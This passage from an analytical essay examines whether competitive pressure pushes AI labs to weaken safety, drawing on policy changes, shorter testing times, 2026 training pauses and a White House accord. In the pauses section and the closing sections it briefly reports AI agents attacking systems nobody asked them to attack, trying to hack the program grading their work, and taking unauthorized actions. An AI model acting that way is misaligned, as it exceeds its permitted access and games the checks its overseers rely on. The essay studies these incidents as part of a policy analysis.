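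This study is better evidence than the experiment because it concerns professionals whose careers were at stake and includes a group under less pressure. However, it measures quality rather than safety. A poor structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, and another team can redo it. A team also risks its own reputation by publishing one, so the study shows that people will rush even when they bear some of the harm. It can't show how far they would go if a mistake could destroy the whole field, including them.

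Nobody has done a comparable study of AI labs. It would need an objective measure of each model's safety and a comparison group of developers who build similar models without caring who finishes first.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The largest labs publish policies on which safeguards they will have in place before they train or release more dangerous models. Some of these policies now explicitly depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of its safeguards might depend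 on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic made a larger change when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the new text, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem" and argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor.

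This is direct evidence that competition changed a written commitment, but much weaker evidence that it changed what Anthropic did. In a later revision, Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up the promise because it expected the pressure, before any lab had forced the choice. According to its list of versions, Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and a policy it can rewrite that often doesn't bind it very tightly, whether toward more caution or less.

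A conditional promise isn't always worse than an unconditional one. In the middle range of the earlier two-lab example, both labs can stay careful indefinitely if each is willing to be careful as long as the other is. OpenAI's clause gives its rivals a small reason to keep their safeguards, since dropping them could lead OpenAI to weaken its own. The danger is that one lab misjudges another's safeguards, or that a lab that cares little about safety weakens its safeguards first and the rest follow.

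Testing times are more direct evidence of how companies behave. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, after previously giving them months. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. These explanations could both be true, and shorter tests aren't necessarily less thorough. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a test lasting a few days might miss them.

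Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 filing as saying that the company won't slow down alone and expects to lose without automated AI research, which would also be evidence of competitive pressure. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so a warning that delays could hurt the business doesn't establish how much they would hurt. The statement about automated research is more informative because Anthropic is telling investors that the activity its chief executive considers most dangerous to rush is commercially important.

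Employees describe similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories know their workplaces well, but they may be more worried than colleagues who didn't sign.

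### Pauses and delays in 2026

If competition always won, no lab would slow down by itself. Both OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times in 2026.

| Announced | What the lab delayed | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | A cyberattack by its own agents, and a model with possibly critical hacking ability |
| August, OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date | To gather more evidence that its models behave as intended |
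| Around September 1, Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in July |
| November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face cyberattack, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The economic damage was minimal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that one of Anthropic's incidents involved unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5.

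OpenAI later accepted expense and delays for the sake of safety. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from new security controls. It also estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the activity being monitored. That extra computation would matter to a lab that needs all its chips to keep up with a rival. On August 7, OpenAI had already said that it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI made this commitment under the same framework to which it had added the clause about rivals.

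These pauses followed a visible failure or a worrying test result, when carrying on as before would have risked another accident, stricter regulation and lost customers. They are therefore about as consistent with the argument that profit rewards caution as with sincere concern. Anthropic's November delay is a better test of the two explanations, because Amodei says it wasn't prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. It also began only weeks after the share filing.

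Amodei's September essay called for all labs to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right," as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

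The speed of OpenAI's response is some evidence for the race to the top. But OpenAI copied a practice that doesn't in itself delay any model. Agreeing on a slower pace is harder, partly because competitors that jointly limit output may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* also describes how difficult it will be for all the frontier developers to agree on a method.

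On November 30, Amodei added a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The company calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days, from every frontier lab. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

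### How much time the delays buy

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" for labs that are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model, however, implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the model underestimates the effect slightly.

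The two figures measure different things. A pause in one training run can cost a company sales without giving society much more time. Anthropic's customers may get the next model six weeks late, but its researchers keep working in the meantime. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 12 percent less compute, so a three-month run would take about 11 fewer days. Some of the remaining delay matters little because existing models can keep speeding up research.

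The cost in sales may not be large either. In the earlier illustration, having the best model was worth about $480 million a month to Anthropic. Six weeks without that income would cost about $660 million, or 0.05 percent of the company's value after its first day of trading. On those numbers, the delay shows that Anthropic will give up a noticeable amount of money for safety, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would give up its position.

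The waiting period does more if Anthropic keeps it.

| Waiting period, if applied throughout the takeoff | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and all are very uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the same underlying model as Lifland, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The delays are short because a lab can keep using its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

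In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If Gould and Bostock's two estimates are extended in a straight line, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. Häggström writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day offer is so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless." Lifland is more positive, partly because the offer gives a lab practice at slowing down, but believes that a delay of many years is necessary and would require an agreement with China.

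The delays are small, as the race argument predicts for a lab acting alone. They would also be small if Amodei thinks the danger is manageable, and he does write that stopping or pausing AI development would be undesirable as well as infeasible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages other labs to do both.

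Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement, according to Parekh. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to be ruinous, though the shares had fallen the week before and may have been recovering anyway. But the pledges to slow down unsettled some startups that rely on the labs' models, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*.

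### The White House Accord

A common rule would slow every lab at once, but the US government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits are internal and external, and the White House is considering making the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

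The companies were later given until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

None of these terms limits how fast a lab may develop stronger models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor checks whether a company follows its controls, so a lab whose controls allow it to train a stronger model every three months can do so and still pass the audit. Gan's prediction that the Accord will leave the race about as fast as before is therefore reasonable.

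Audits could still slow development indirectly. A two-week audit that runs alongside a lab's other work changes nothing. If labs may not release or use a model until its audit ends, they all wait the same two weeks and no lab's chance of winning changes. Auditors who reported on unreleased models could also make it harder to race in secret, which would make a slower pace easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The Accord would help in that way only if auditors' findings reached the other labs or the public.

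### Pressure, harm and other causes

There is strong evidence that labs feel competitive pressure. Their executives and employees describe it, it appears in their policies, and Anthropic gave up a promise because of it. Some of these people benefit from blaming rivals, since doing so helps their company ask for rules that bind those rivals too. But Anthropic gave up a real promise and drew public criticism for it.

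There is much less evidence that the pressure has caused harm. The most obvious candidate is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. OpenAI writes that it had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous and hadn't applied it to every training run that used tools. Competition may explain this gap, since broader monitoring takes a lot of compute and time, but OpenAI may also have just misjudged which activities were dangerous, as a company with no rivals could have done. Blaming competition would require records showing that staff proposed the missing protections and managers turned them down to save time, and nobody has published such records.

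Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents, even though it markets itself partly on safety. Competition may have affected both companies. Or perhaps nobody yet knows how to contain such capable agents, in which case slowing down would have prevented accidents only if labs had learned to contain the agents before building them.

The labs' response is mild evidence that they had misjudged the risk. If they had knowingly accepted the risk of such an incident to move faster, one accident with little economic damage shouldn't have changed their plans much, but OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold. However, the incident could also have raised the commercial cost of the next one, so a purely profit-seeking lab might have done the same.

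Labs may also hurry because they believe in what they are building. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes this would see each month of delay as lives lost, and would want to move fast even with no competitor. A lab's mission can also make it seem right to relax safeguards. When Anthropic changed its policy, it argued that a careful lab that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and let the least careful developers set the pace. This argument only works if the lab has rivals, whether or not it wants to earn more than they do.

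Competition between countries adds to the pressure. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats competition between countries separately from commercial competition, which it credits with giving people choice and preventing any one company from gaining too much power. A rule against racing could put those benefits at risk.

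These causes call for different remedies. A common rule for American labs would remove much of the commercial reason to hurry, but it wouldn't reduce a lab's fear of falling behind China and could increase it. A lab driven by its mission would obey the rule but lobby to loosen it. If the main problem is error, labs could become safer without slowing down much by sharing what they learn from accidents and letting outsiders look for mistakes, as long as accidents stay small enough to learn from.
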